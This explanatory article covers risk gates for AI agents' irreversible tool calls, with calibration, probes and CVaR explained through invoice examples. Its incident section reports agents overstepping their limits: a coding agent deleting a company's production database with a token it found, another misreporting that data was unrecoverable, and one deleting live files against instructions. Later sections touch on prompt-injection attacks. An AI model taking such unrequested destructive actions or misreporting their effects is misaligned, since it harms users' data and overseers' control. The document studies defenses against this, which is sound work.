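# Gating irreversible actions by AI agents with learned risk estimates

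## Irreversible tool calls and the parts of a risk gate

An AI agent is a program in which a language model carries out a task by acting on other software, such as by reading files, querying databases, sending messages or paying bills. The model only produces text, so it acts by writing a tool call, a structured request that names an outside function and supplies its inputs. The surrounding program runs the function and returns the result to the model, which writes its next call. Some of these calls have effects that are impossible or impractical to undo.

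A gate decides whether a tool call may run directly. In the gates described here, a trained model gives each proposed call a risk estimate, a number for how likely the call is to do harm or how much loss it may cause. If the estimate is above a threshold, the call goes to a fallback, which may be a check, a simulation, a question to the user, a request for a person's approval, a safer route or a stop.

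### What a call can leave behind

A tool call contains more than the tool's name. *AgentTrust* (2026) describes a system that intercepts agents' actions and records the type of each action (file deletion, shell command, network request or one of eight others), the tool, its parameters, the raw command text or web address, and the session it belongs to. These details matter because the same database tool can look up a customer's address with one command and erase the customer table with the next.

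Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, sort agents' actions into four classes by what it would take to undo them:

- A read-only call changes nothing outside the agent. Reading a file is the plain example.
- A reversible call has an exact inverse. Deleting a newly created file puts things back as they were.
- A compensable call has no exact inverse, but a further action leads to a state that the people concerned can accept. A refund offsets a mistaken charge to a customer, though both entries stay on the statement.
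- An irreversible call has no compensation, or only one at a prohibitive price. Examples are a settled bank transfer and the deletion of the only copy of some data.

The scheme follows the saga, a technique database researchers introduced in 1987 for long transactions. Each step in a saga has a compensating step that runs if a later step fails.

The boundaries between these classes are less clear than the list suggests. Zhai and colleagues count a sent email as compensable, because the sender can send a correction. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) classifies any intended delivery of content to outsiders as irreversible, because no correction makes the recipient forget it. The paper also sets three conditions for exact restoration: a full record of the earlier state exists, the actor can write it back without another person's help, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change.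 Even then, restoring can do damage. In the paper's file experiments, restoring a saved copy of the whole file erased a colleague's later edits in all eight cases where there were any. A call's class therefore depends on its circumstances more than on the tool's name.

Payments are among the harder actions to reverse. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) classifies drafting a memo as fully reversible, blocking a card as partially reversible, and releasing a wire transfer as irreversible.

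### The PocketOS deletion

On Friday 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company whose software car-rental firms use for reservations and payments. The agent was Cursor, an AI code editor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. The company's founder, Jer Crane, gave the first account in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, the copy of a system on which developers try out changes, when it ran into a credential mismatch. It tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's hosting provider, though nobody had asked for a deletion. It looked for a token, a string of characters that authorises commands to Railway, found one in an unrelated file, and sent a single request. Nine seconds later the production data was gone, along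 with the backups Railway stored in the same volume. PocketOS had to use a three-month-old copy, and on Saturday customers arrived to collect cars but the rental firms had no record of their bookings.

Few safeguards applied to that request. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, but it could also delete volumes. Railway's API, the interface through which programs send it commands, required no confirmation and did not separate staging from production. A legal commentary on Mondaq points out that the agent's configuration did not require a person's approval before destructive commands. According to Crane, the agent's instructions included a rule against running destructive commands unasked, but nothing enforced it.

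Mahmoud Abdelwahab confirms most of this in Railway's own account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. He writes that the request carried a valid token and that the API ran it as it would have run a request from a deployment script. The deletion took effect at once through the API, but he says it could have been undone for 48 hours if made by hand in Railway's dashboard, a difference that matters for the classes above. Crane says that every Railway token has full powers, but Abdelwahab says that narrower ones existed and that the steps for creating a token did not make the choice clear. The narrower tokens he lists for this kind of use limit a holder to one workspace, project or environment, and he mentions none that would permit domain changes and forbid deletions.

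Crane wrote before the outcome was known. On 27 April he announced that Railway had recovered the data (Tom's Hardware, 2026). Railway has since extended the 48-hour delay to deletions through the API.

PocketOS could not undo the deletion, and for more than 30 hours Railway could not tell Crane whether anyone could. Waghmare and Sufi have an extra class, "hard to recover", for calls whose repair depends on an outside party, and with hindsight the deletion belongs there. But a gate has to classify a call before it runs, using what is known at the time. Eleven days earlier, another Railway customer had mistakenly deleted the wrong volume, and in the support thread, *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a Railway employee told him that such deletions were immediate and permanent. A gate that used Railway's stated policy on 24 April would have been right to rate the call irreversible.

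The agent's own claims cannot replace such a source. IT Brew's *How reversible is an agentic mistake?* (2026) describes the July 2025 case in which an agent from the coding company Replit deleted a customer's database and told him that nobody could restore it. The database was restored from saved checkpoints. The PocketOS agent made the opposite error and underestimated the harm. When asked for an explanation afterwards, it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. A model's later account of its reasons is weak evidence of what led to the call, but a check could have looked up in advance which environment the volume served.

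A more recent report is less certain because it rests on a Reddit post that has since disappeared. TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* of 25 September 2026 describes how Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, allegedly deleted 48,218 of a developer's live files in 103 seconds. According to TechRadar's longer account, *'I broke something'*, the developer had told the agent to repair copies and leave the originals alone. The test copy contained 614 junctions, which are Windows folders that point to another location, and a clean-up of the copy followed them into the live project. The clean-up also destroyed the contents stored in Git, the version-control system that might have restored the files. Claude Code has an undo function, but Türkiye Gazetesi's *Yapay zeka ajanı 48 bin dosyayı sildi* notes that it does not cover files deleted by shell commands. If the story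 is accurate, the command looked like the removal of a disposable copy, and only inspecting the disk could have revealed that it would delete live files.

### One call through a gate

Suppose an agent that handles a firm's bills proposes to pay $50,000 into a supplier's account. The gate holds the call while a learned model uses the call, the task and the recent history to estimate the risk, say a 4% chance that the payment is wrong. If the threshold is 1%, the gate sends the payment to the fallback instead of running it directly. The fallback might compare the account number with the one on file. If the estimate had been 0.3%, the payment would have run immediately.

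*CORA* (Feng, Du and colleagues, 2026) builds a gate of this kind for agents that operate phone apps. The agent proposes a tap, a swipe or some typing. A model called the Guardian scores the risk of that action from 0 to 1, given the user's goal, the current screen and what has happened so far. The action runs if its score is at or below a threshold. If the score is higher, another model explains why the action looks risky and picks one of three fallbacks: ask the user to confirm, send the agent back to reconsider, or abort.

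The decision to allow an action should depend on the size of the consequence as well as the probability of error. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *CASEL*, give the example of a search and a bank transfer that each have a 20% chance of being wrong. The agent can repeat a bad search with little loss. They therefore multiply the chance of failure by the size of the consequence to get an expected loss. For the payment above, the expected loss is 4% of $50,000, or $2,000. For a $100 invoice with the same score it is $4, so a threshold between those amounts would hold the large payment and allow the small one. In their simulation, a gate that ranked actions by expected loss left 5.8% of task runs with a seriously harmful action, against 14.75% for a gate that ranked them by probability alone, with the same fallbacks and the same amount of computation. The simulation relied on assumptions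 about how well each fallback works, so these figures compare ways of allocating checks and do not predict results in use.

The alternative is a fixed rule, such as always asking before a deletion. A rule needs no training data, anyone can read it, and one enforced at Railway's API would have interrupted the PocketOS call however confident a model's score had been. But it interrupts many harmless calls. Waghmare and Sufi replayed recorded runs of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, to count how often various policies would have paused. A rule that pauses every call that changes something stopped 1,895 times in 1,209 ordinary runs, about one call in five. Only 118 of the 770 runs that had originally succeeded would have finished without a prompt. The rule paused 18 of the 29 attacks that could be traced to a particular action. The other 11 count as dangerous only if fetching a web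 page, which looks like reading, is treated as a way for data to leak out. A narrower rule, for high-severity calls only, cut the pauses to 1,087 and caught 9 of the 29 attacks.

A learned estimate can distinguish calls that a rule has to treat alike, such as two payments of the same amount, one of which goes to an account the supplier has never used. But someone has to collect and label past actions, every step waits for a model to score it, and the score can be wrong in ways that are hard to see. A learned gate can also prevent less serious harm than a simple rule. In Zhang and colleagues' results, when the only fallback was automatic verification, the gate that ranked by estimated error probability left 19.25% of runs with serious harm. Verifying every action that changes something left 15.5% and used less computation. The learned gate let more tasks succeed (48% against 44%), which fits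 its design, since it looked for likely errors regardless of how much harm they would do.

*NEXUS* (2026) combines hand-written rules with a learned score. The rules do most of the detecting, and when exactly one critical rule fires, the score determines whether the system blocks the plan or asks the user. This raised the accuracy of choosing among four responses by 27 percentage points, but the benchmark was synthetic and its test set had only about 64 cases.

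### A worked example: 10,000 invoices

Suppose an agent proposes 10,000 invoice payments a month, and 1% of them are wrong because they are duplicates, have mistyped amounts, or go to account numbers that a fraudster supplied. This 1% is the base rate, the share of all proposed actions that are harmful. Of the 100 wrong payments, 90 lose $100 each and 10 lose $50,000 each. Without a gate, the firm loses $509,000 a month, including $500,000 from the ten largest errors.

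Suppose we now add a gate that lets through 10% of harmful actions (its miss rate) and stops 2% of harmless ones (its false alarm rate).

| | Stopped | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong payments | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Correct payments | 198 | 9,702 | 9,900 |
| All payments | 288 | 9,712 | 10,000 |

Of the 288 stops, 90 are justified, or 31%. More than two thirds of the payments that land on somebody's desk are in order, even though the gate errs on only one correct payment in fifty. The reason is that correct payments outnumber wrong ones 99 to 1. With base rate *b*, miss rate *m* and false alarm rate *f*, the justified share of stops is

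*b*(1 − *m*) / [*b*(1 − *m*) + (1 − *b*)*f*].

If the agent improves until only one payment in a thousand is wrong and the gate doesn't change, the share of stops that are justified falls to about 4%, which makes the gate more tiresome to work with. At the original error rate, a fixed rule of checking every payment would stop all 10,000 payments, with 1% of the stops justified, and would catch all 100 errors if the checks themselves never failed.

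The table doesn't show which ten wrong payments got through. The miss rate is 10% whichever ten they were, but the firm loses $1,000 if all ten were small and $500,000 if they were the ten large ones. In the second case, the gate has saved the firm $9,000.

These rates also don't measure whether the gate's scores are calibrated. Calibration is the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies, so about 5% of the payments scored at 5% should prove wrong. Distribution shift is a difference between the cases used to calibrate the gate and the cases it meets in use. It could occur, for example, if the firm bought a foreign subsidiary and invoices began to arrive in formats absent from the old data. If the shift raised the false alarm rate from 2% to 6% and nothing else changed, the gate would stop 594 correct payments a month, and the share of its stops that were justified would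 fall from 31% to 13%.

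## Estimating the chance that a proposed action is harmful

The invoice example took the gate's scores as given. In practice, a model learns them from past actions labelled harmful or harmless. How good the scores are depends on what information the model gets, what the labels record, and how the model's raw output is converted into a probability.

### What goes in and what the score means

*Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?* (2026) describes a check that runs before each tool call. The check receives the user's request, up to 20 earlier steps, the full arguments of the proposed call, the tool's schema (the inputs it accepts) and notes on its effects, but not the agent's reasoning. It returns only "allow" or "block", and the call doesn't run if the check crashes or times out. CORA, the phone-app gate from Feng and colleagues, also reads the current screen. A check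 at PocketOS would have needed similar information about the state of the environment.

A risk score that ignores the user's request can be nearly useless. *NEXUS* works from a structured plan, which lists the steps an agent intends to take with their tools, arguments and permissions, and ignores the wording of the request. In its developers' test on AgentHarm, a benchmark of 176 harmful and 176 harmless tasks that often call for the same tools, it flagged 70.5% of the harmful plans. Only 50.8% of its flags were correct, which means it also flagged about 68% of the harmless plans.

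Systems also differ in what they predict. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (2026) estimates the chance that a remembered claim behind an action is false, and uses it to estimate the chance that a precondition of the action fails. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) classifies the next call as low, medium or high risk. Other systems predict whether a call is incorrect, or whether a violation will follow some steps later. These targets can easily differ for the same action. For example, a transfer to a fraudster is harmful even if the agent executes it correctly, and a badly worded search is usually harmless despite the error.

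### Where the labels come from

Audits are the most direct source of labels. For a benchmark of coding agents' runs, Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Actions Alone Do Not Ensure Safe Agents*, had a language model list the safety steps each agent had left undone, such as deleting a decrypted file. Two software engineers independently checked every list and agreed on the complete list in 82.2% of cases before discussing their differences. Among runs by the model GLM-5.3 that passed their functional tests, 56.92% left a required safety step undone and 30.00% contained a forbidden action. A gate that scores proposed calls can't catch harm from an omitted step, because the agent never proposes a call for it to block.

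Small labelling errors matter a lot when harm is rare. If auditors of the 10,000 invoices caught all 100 wrong payments but mislabelled 1% of the 9,900 correct ones, they would add 99 false positives. Scores that matched those labels perfectly would be, on average, about twice as high as they should be.

Users' own decisions are easier to collect, since any agent that asks for permission produces them, but they are poor evidence of harm. In the user study in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025), when participants thought a task needed data that it didn't, they shared that data about 78% of the time. They also withheld some data that tasks did need, including Social Security numbers in about 46% of cases. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) describes an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of agent actions. They had explicitly approved most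 of the actions that went beyond the agent's authority. A model trained on those approvals would learn to score such actions as safe.

In simulated runs, actions can be labelled as safe or unsafe from their recorded effects. *MobileGrail* (2026) uses one model to invent an attack on a phone agent and another to build the accounts and messages the attack requires, then lets an agent attempt the task. The simulated backend records what each action changes. A run counts as unsafe only if it had an effect the user hadn't authorised, and the step that caused that effect is labelled unsafe. Each unsafe run is paired with a harmless one, such as the same operation after a request that authorises it, so that a model can't simply learn to flag the operation every time. *StepGuard* (2026) similarly contrasts safe and unsafe continuations of the same opening steps.

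Labels on single steps suit a gate better than labels on whole runs. *DreamGuard* (2026) counts an unsafe run as caught if the guard intervenes at any point before the run ends, so an alarm raised one step after a wire transfer would count as a success.

A drawback of simulation is that the designer decides how common harm is. If every unsafe run is paired with a harmless one, about half the runs are harmful, compared with 1% of the invoices.

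### Hand-made features: the NEXUS score

The simplest estimator is a small classifier on features that people have chosen. *NEXUS* reduces each plan to nine numbers:

- the number of steps;
- three yes-or-no indicators, for whether any step is irreversible, touches sensitive data or deletes something;
- three counts, of file, database and network steps;
- the total estimated cost;
- the number of different tool categories.

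The program puts the features on a common scale by subtracting each feature's average in the training data and dividing by its standard deviation. Logistic regression then computes a weighted sum, *z* = *w*₁*x*₁ + … + *w*₉*x*₉ + *b*, and converts it to a number between 0 and 1 with the sigmoid function, σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)). Training finds the weights that make the recorded labels most probable.

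The whole monitor takes about 0.2 milliseconds per plan, and its nine weights are easy to inspect. But the features capture little of a call's contents, and they can't distinguish between two equal payments to different accounts. *NEXUS* handles such details with a separate inspector that searches the arguments for credentials, sensitive paths and suspicious web addresses.

### A guard model's class probability

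A guard model is a language model trained to label text or actions as safe or unsafe. Before writing its verdict, it computes a raw score, called a logit, for every possible next word. If "safe" and "unsafe" are the only possible verdicts, the probability of "unsafe" is σ(*z*_unsafe − *z*_safe), where *z* is a verdict's logit and σ is the sigmoid function. CORA instead adds a small layer, the risk head, that converts the model's internal representation into a single logit, then applies the sigmoid to get the score without a written verdict.

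Developers can deliberately train such a score to differ from the true probability. Harmful actions are rare in CORA's training data, so Feng and colleagues multiply the penalty on harmful cases by a weight ω greater than 1. For an action with a true probability of harm *p*, the score that minimises this loss is ω*p*/(ω*p* + 1 − *p*). With a weight of 10, a 1% risk gets a score of 9.2%. This is acceptable in CORA because the scores only need to rank actions correctly, and the threshold is chosen afterwards from calibration data. But a firm that multiplied this score by the size of a payment would overstate its expected loss about ninefold.

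*Safety Reconstructed* (Lek, Mălan and colleagues, 2026) describes LLaDA-Guard, a guard model that hides parts of a text and measures how well it can fill them in, first assuming the text is unsafe and then assuming it is safe. The sigmoid of the difference between the two log-likelihoods is the estimated probability that the text is unsafe. This calculation assumes that safe and unsafe texts are equally common. If only 1% of cases are harmful, the odds must be divided by 99, which lowers a score of 90% to 8.3%.

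Guard models can also react more to the context than to the content they should judge. Lek and colleagues paired each of 250 safe responses with a safe prompt and then with an unsafe one, and asked for a verdict on the response alone. The unsafe prompt raised the share of responses labelled unsafe by 42.4 percentage points for Qwen3Guard and 30.8 for WildGuard, compared with 6.0 for LLaDA-Guard.

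### Asking a language model for a probability

A developer can also ask a language model how sure it is. In *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026), the model states its confidence as a whole number up to 100, and the program divides by 100 and corrects the result with a function fitted to held-out data. This needs no access to the model's logits or weights. But the scale is coarse. It has no value between 0% and 1%, so the model couldn't state the 0.3% risk assigned to the harmless payment in the earlier example.

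The answers also tend to be too confident. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) tested three ways of prompting agents for their confidence, and the stated confidence was consistently higher than the success rate with all three. The paper attributes this to asking after the agent has settled on an action, which encourages it to justify its choice. It concludes that the numbers are useful for ranking actions but need to be recalibrated before they can be used as probabilities.

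Recalibrating agents' stated confidence may not be enough to make it an effective safeguard. *Real-Time Trust Verification for Safe Agentic Actions using TrustBench* (2026) recalibrated stated confidence against judged correctness and used the result to screen a set of actions already known to be harmful. This alone reduced the number of harmful actions only marginally, but combining it with run-time checks cut the number to about 10–13% of the original. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* uses stated confidence as only one feature in a logistic regression, alongside the age, source and consistency of a claim.

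### Probes on internal activations

A probe is a small classifier whose inputs are a language model's activations, the numbers its layers compute while it processes text. In *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model*, Yeats, Kennedy and colleagues (2026) took the activations **h** at the last token of each tool call and fitted *p* = σ(**w**·**h** + *b*). This is the same logistic regression as in *NEXUS*, with a long vector of activations in place of nine chosen features.

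The evaluation tested probes on 18 models, with 750 function-calling problems each, and excluded models that got 20% or more of the calls wrong. For most of the remaining models, the probes' AUROC was above 0.80. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen incorrect call gets a higher score than a randomly chosen correct one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. AUROC was about 0.06 higher on average for 70-billion-parameter models than for those with about 8 billion, and probes did better in the middle to late layers. Many probes also detected kinds of error that were absent from their training data, with an AUROC above 0.75.

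Some of these errors, such as an argument of the right type with the wrong value, are hard to catch by other means. In a payment system, that could be a well-formed account number belonging to someone else. But the labels record whether a call was correct, not whether it did harm, and the problems were short and clean. Each test set also held fewer than about 45 errors, since there were fewer than 150 errors among 750 calls and 30% of the calls were kept for testing. A probe also needs access to activations, which companies that sell a model as an online service don't normally give customers.

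Probes might detect risks that guard models' verdicts miss. *Agent Safety From Within* (2026) studies runs that are unsafe as a whole even though no single message is harmful. It reports that this risk can be read from guard models' activations even though it is missing from their outputs.

A probe can easily learn the wrong distinction. *Exposure Is Not Commitment* (2026) studied 280 runs of an agent. In 240 of them, the agent met instructions planted by an attacker. It followed them in 141 runs and did nothing unsafe in 99. The remaining 40 runs were clean. A probe trained to separate the 141 unsafe runs from all the others flagged every unsafe run before the unsafe step, but it was mostly detecting that an attack had taken place. A gate built on it would stop many agents that had ignored the attack. A probe trained only on the attacked runs could still partly separate the unsafe runs from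 the safe ones, though the better of two classifiers trained on the visible text did equally well (0.855 against 0.853 on the paper's measure).

### Two measures of calibration

Expected calibration error, or ECE, compares scores with outcomes in groups. We sort test cases into bins by score, for instance 0–10%, 10–20% and so on. In each bin *k* we take the gap between the average score *s*ₖ and the share of cases that proved harmful, *h*ₖ, and then average the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of cases *n*ₖ out of *n*:

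ECE = Σₖ (*n*ₖ/*n*) · |*s*ₖ − *h*ₖ|.

Studies of guard models usually group predictions by the model's confidence in its verdict rather than by its score for "unsafe", so a 1% score for "unsafe" counts as 99% confidence in "safe".

The Brier score is the average squared distance between each score *p*ᵢ and the outcome *y*ᵢ, which is 1 for a harmful case and 0 for a harmless one:

Brier = (1/*n*) Σᵢ (*p*ᵢ − *y*ᵢ)².

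Lower is better for both the Brier score and expected calibration error (ECE). ECE measures only calibration, while the Brier score also reflects how well a model separates harmful cases from harmless ones, so one can improve while the other worsens. *ProbGuard* (2026), which estimates the risk that a language model will write something unsafe, compared different inputs for its estimator. For Qwen3-8B, switching from token probabilities to broader signals from the output distribution improved the Brier score from 0.0159 to 0.0141 but worsened the ECE from 0.0179 to 0.0249.

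There is little evidence on which family of estimator is best calibrated for tool calls. Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2026) offer a rough comparison in *Process Supervision of Confidence Margin for Calibrated LLM Reasoning*, using estimates of the chance that an answer to a mathematics problem is right. Average expected calibration error was 18.9 percentage points for stated confidence, 23.2 for confidence taken from logits, and between 9.1 and 13.0 for probes. They trained the underlying model differently in each case, so the differences can't be attributed to the probes alone.

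### Recalibrating a score

Recalibration fits a function from raw scores to probabilities on a calibration set, which consists of labelled cases not used in training. Three procedures are common.

- Platt scaling fits *p* = σ(*az* + *c*), where *z* is the raw score. It chooses the slope *a* and the offset *c* that make the calibration labels most probable.
- Isotonic regression assumes only that a higher score never means a lower risk. Put the cases in order of score and give each its label, 0 or 1. Wherever a value is higher than the next one, merge the two and give both their average, and repeat until no value falls. The labels 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 1 become 0, 0, ½, ½, 1, 1.
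- Temperature scaling divides the logit by one number *T*, giving *p* = σ(*z*/*T*), and chooses *T* on held-out data. With *T* = 2, a score of 98.2% becomes 88.1%.

Isotonic regression can follow any rising curve, but with few cases it fits their noise. In the small example, it assigns zero risk to the two lowest-scoring cases based on one label each. Temperature scaling, by contrast, can be too inflexible. *UniGuard* (2026) notes that it can reduce overconfidence but never changes which class is more probable. It moves every score towards or away from 50%, so a *T* of 2 lowers a score of 98.2% but raises one of 1.8% to 11.9%. When harm is rarer in use than in training, all the scores need to be lowered together, which Platt scaling can do through its offset but temperature scaling can't.

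None of the three methods can rank a harmful call above a harmless one if the raw scores ranked it lower. For a gate with a single threshold on probability, Platt or temperature scaling has the same effect as moving the threshold. Recalibration is useful when something else depends on the probability's value, as when the gate multiplies a 4% risk by $50,000.

### How far to trust the NEXUS figures

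The *NEXUS* developers generated 428 synthetic plans from nine templates. They used 300 for training and kept 60 of these as the calibration set. The paper gives these results on held-out plans:

| Score | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Raw logistic regression | 0.085 | 0.051 |
| After Platt scaling | 0.013 | 0.041 |
| After isotonic regression | 0.012 | 0.038 |

Platt scaling cut the calibration error by a factor of about 6.5. The developers reasonably chose it over isotonic regression because isotonic regression can overfit with only 60 cases. They also claim that Platt scaling had the lowest expected calibration error (ECE), but their own table contradicts this.

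The test set is small and its size is uncertain. The paper reports 300 training, 63 validation and 128 test plans, which add up to 491. Since 300 and 128 make 428, the test plans seem to include the 63 on which the developers chose their thresholds. The paper also compares two pairs of thresholds, with accuracies of 0.667 and 0.651 in choosing among the four responses. These accuracies are consistent with 42 and 41 correct out of 63, so the two pairs seem to differ by one case. The test set is also too small, with 128 plans spread over 15 bins, to show whether an ECE of 0.012 is better than one of 0.013.

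The reported Brier score of 0.041 is also inconsistent with the reported share of unsafe plans caught. With a threshold of 0.70 and without the rules, the calibrated score caught 37.9% of the 103 unsafe test plans and missed 64. Each missed plan had a score below 0.70, so it added at least 0.3² = 0.09 to the sum of squared errors. Over 128 plans, the missed ones alone bring the Brier score to at least 0.045. Perhaps the figures come from different versions of the scorer or different sets of plans.

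Even if the calibration figures are sound, they hold for a set in which 80% of the plans are unsafe. Suppose only 1% were harmful, as with the invoices, but the features of each kind of plan, harmful and harmless, stayed the same. A score of 70%, at which *NEXUS* asks the user to confirm a plan that breaks no rule, would then mean a risk of about 0.6%.

### How a low average error can hide a bad gate

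A scorer that gives every invoice a 1% risk has an ECE of zero, because exactly 1% of the invoices are wrong. But it is useless for gating, since any threshold either stops all 10,000 payments or lets them all through. Its Brier score is 0.0099. The gate from the earlier table, which caught 90 of the 100 wrong payments, does only slightly better, with 0.0072 if it gives each group of payments its true error rate (31% for those it stopped and 0.1% for the rest). When harm is rare, nearly all squared errors are tiny even for a useless scorer, so a Brier score means little unless it is compared with the constant scorer's.

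A scorer can also have a low ECE while badly underestimating the risk of a few calls. Suppose that 1% of calls get a score of 2% but prove harmful 20% of the time, while all other scores are correct. The gap is 18 percentage points on one call in a hundred, so the ECE is 0.18 points, or 0.0018, about a seventh of the *NEXUS* figure. Among 10,000 payments, 100 would be such calls, and 20 of them would be harmful instead of the two expected from their scores. A gate with a threshold of 5% would let all 20 through.

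Like the miss rate, ECE gives every case the same weight, regardless of how much harm it causes. Separate results for each tool and each range of amounts would reveal the error if there were enough labelled cases. But a calibration set of 60 would contain, on average, less than one call from the bad group.

### Calibration errors of common guard models

Lek and colleagues tested 13 guard models on seven benchmarks. For the results below, LLaDA-Guard was not trained on any of these benchmarks. The table shows nine of the models, with ECE in percentage points.

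| Guard model | Average ECE | Lowest and highest on one benchmark | Average Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-Guard 8B | 8.8 | 1.9 – 16.0 | 0.085 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 9.5 | 2.5 – 26.6 | 0.098 |
| WildGuard 7B | 10.9 | 2.1 – 23.8 | 0.104 |
| Granite Guardian 3.2 5B | 11.8 | 2.5 – 29.5 | 0.108 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 11.9 | 2.5 – 21.1 | 0.119 |
| NemoGuard 8B | 12.6 | 3.5 – 30.5 | 0.104 |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 12.7 | 3.4 – 27.1 | 0.127 |
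| Qwen3Guard 8B | 13.8 | 3.2 – 26.9 | 0.113 |
| Granite Guardian 3.0 2B | 25.8 | 3.3 – 65.4 | 0.207 |

LLaDA-Guard ranks first in a comparison its own developers ran. The content moderation benchmarks test whether a prompt or a written response is unsafe, and none contains tool calls. The results therefore don't measure how wrong these models' scores would be for payments or deletions.

The model that ranks best is not necessarily the best calibrated. Qwen3Guard 8B was the best of the 13 models at ranking unsafe text above safe text, but seven others had a lower average ECE. Calibration error also depends heavily on the material, even without the wider loss of calibration that unfamiliar inputs can cause. Granite Guardian 3.0 2B's calibration error was 3.3 points on one set of responses and 65.4 on a set of harmless prompts that sound alarming, such as a question about how to kill a mosquito.

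## Estimating rare and large losses

A calibrated score gives the chance that a payment is wrong, but the cost of an error varies. In the invoice example, a wrong payment costs the firm either $100 or $50,000, and the $50,000 error occurs only once in a thousand payments. To limit these rare, large losses, the firm needs a measure of its worst outcomes and enough data to estimate it.

### Value at risk and CVaR

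Let *L* be the loss on a payment, and let *a* be a small fraction, such as 1%. The value at risk at level 1 − *a* is the smallest amount ℓ for which Pr(*L* ≤ ℓ) ≥ 1 − *a*, so at most 1% of payments lose more than the 99% value at risk. Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, is the average loss in the worst fraction *a* of payments. *How Risky Is Your Data-Driven Policy?* (Besbes and Rieger, 2026) explains that if payments with the same loss fall on both sides of the cutoff, the average includes only enough of them to fill the fraction.

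The table compares the invoice payments with a certain fee of $50.90 on every payment.

| | Mean loss | 99% value at risk | CVaR, worst 1% | CVaR, worst 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invoice payments | $50.90 | $0 | $5,090 | $50,000 |
| Certain fee | $50.90 | $50.90 | $50.90 | $50.90 |

The 99% value at risk of the invoices is zero because 9,900 of the 10,000 payments lose nothing. It would still be zero if the ten large errors cost $5 million each. CVaR does depend on the size of those errors. Here it is $5,090, the average loss across the worst 100 payments, which lose $509,000 in total.

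Besbes and Rieger also give an equivalent formula, which they credit to a 2002 paper by Rockafellar and Uryasev:

CVaRₐ(*L*) = min over η of { η + (1/*a*) · E[(*L* − η)₊] }.

Here η is a trial cut-off, and (*L* − η)₊ is the amount by which a loss exceeds it, or zero if it doesn't. With η = 0, the average excess is the mean loss, so the expression is 50.90/0.01 = $5,090. With η = $1,000, ten payments exceed the cut-off by $49,000 each. That averages $49 over all payments, so the expression is 1,000 + 4,900 = $5,900. No cut-off gives less than $5,090, and the value at risk is always one of the cut-offs that reach the minimum. The formula is convenient because minimizing it gives both the value at risk and the average loss in the tail in one step.

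### What CVaR adds for a single call

Suppose a call loses a known amount *L* with probability *p* and otherwise loses nothing. If *p* is at most *a*, the worst fraction *a* of outcomes contains all the losses and some zeros, so its average is *Lp*/*a*. If *p* is larger than *a*, the worst fraction contains only losses, and its average is *L*. Both cases fit one formula:

CVaRₐ = *L* · min(*p*, *a*)/*a*.

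For calls with *p* below *a*, CVaR is the expected loss *pL* divided by a constant. It therefore ranks those calls in the same order as expected loss, however large the losses. Using CVaR for them would not improve a gate that already multiplies probability by consequence, as Zhang and colleagues' gate does.

When the chance of error exceeds the tail fraction *a*, CVaR no longer reflects how likely the error is. With a tail fraction of 1%, a $50,000 payment has a CVaR of $50,000 whether its chance of being wrong is 4% or 90%. A $60,000 payment with a 2% chance of error would have a higher CVaR than either, although its expected loss is $1,200, compared with $45,000 for the payment with a 90% chance of error.

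The same reasoning applies when losses vary in size. If the chance of any loss is at most *a*, the worst fraction *a* of outcomes contains every loss, so CVaR is the mean divided by *a*. *Tail-Influence Sampling for CVaR Policy Evaluation* (Bourigault, Ji and colleagues, 2026) proves a version of this result for agents that act over many steps. The invoices are exactly at the limit for a tail fraction of 1%, since 1% of them are wrong, and their CVaR of $5,090 is the mean loss of $50.90 divided by 0.01. At that tail fraction, CVaR separates the invoices from the certain fee, but it ranks calls that each go wrong less than 1% of the time in the same order as the mean does.

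CVaR is more useful when some loss is fairly likely but its size is uncertain. Deleting a folder is a good example, because other systems may depend on it without the agent's knowledge. Compare two deletions:

- The first has a 20% chance of costing $1,000 in restoration work.
- The second has a 10% chance of costing $1,000 and a 0.1% chance of breaking another system, at a cost of $100,000.

Both deletions have an expected loss of $200, so a gate that used expected loss alone would treat them alike. At a tail fraction of 1%, the first has a CVaR of $1,000. The second has a CVaR of $10,900, because its worst 1% of outcomes consists of the 0.1% that cost $100,000 and another 0.9% that cost $1,000.

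### Losses that add up over a trajectory

Tail estimates also matter when losses accumulate over a trajectory, the whole sequence of an agent's actions on one task. Suppose an agent pays 100 invoices in each trajectory, and each payment has a 1% chance of an error that loses $100. The expected loss is $100 per trajectory. If the errors are independent, the worst 1% of trajectories mostly contain four or five errors and lose about $440 on average.

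Now suppose the agent reads one account number at the start and uses it for all 100 payments, with a 1% chance that the number is wrong. Each payment still has a 1% chance of losing $100, and the expected loss is still $100 a run. But a wrong number now misdirects all 100 payments, so the worst 1% of runs lose $10,000 each. A gate that scores each payment separately would give the same scores in both cases.

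Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, measured how much simulated robots' average number of safety violations per episode differs from the average in their worst episodes. The algorithms they tested train a robot to earn reward while keeping its overall average at or below 25. A robot can meet this limit and still be dangerous. In their example, 90 of 100 episodes have no violations and the other ten have 100 each. The overall average is 10, well below the limit, but the worst tenth of episodes average 100.

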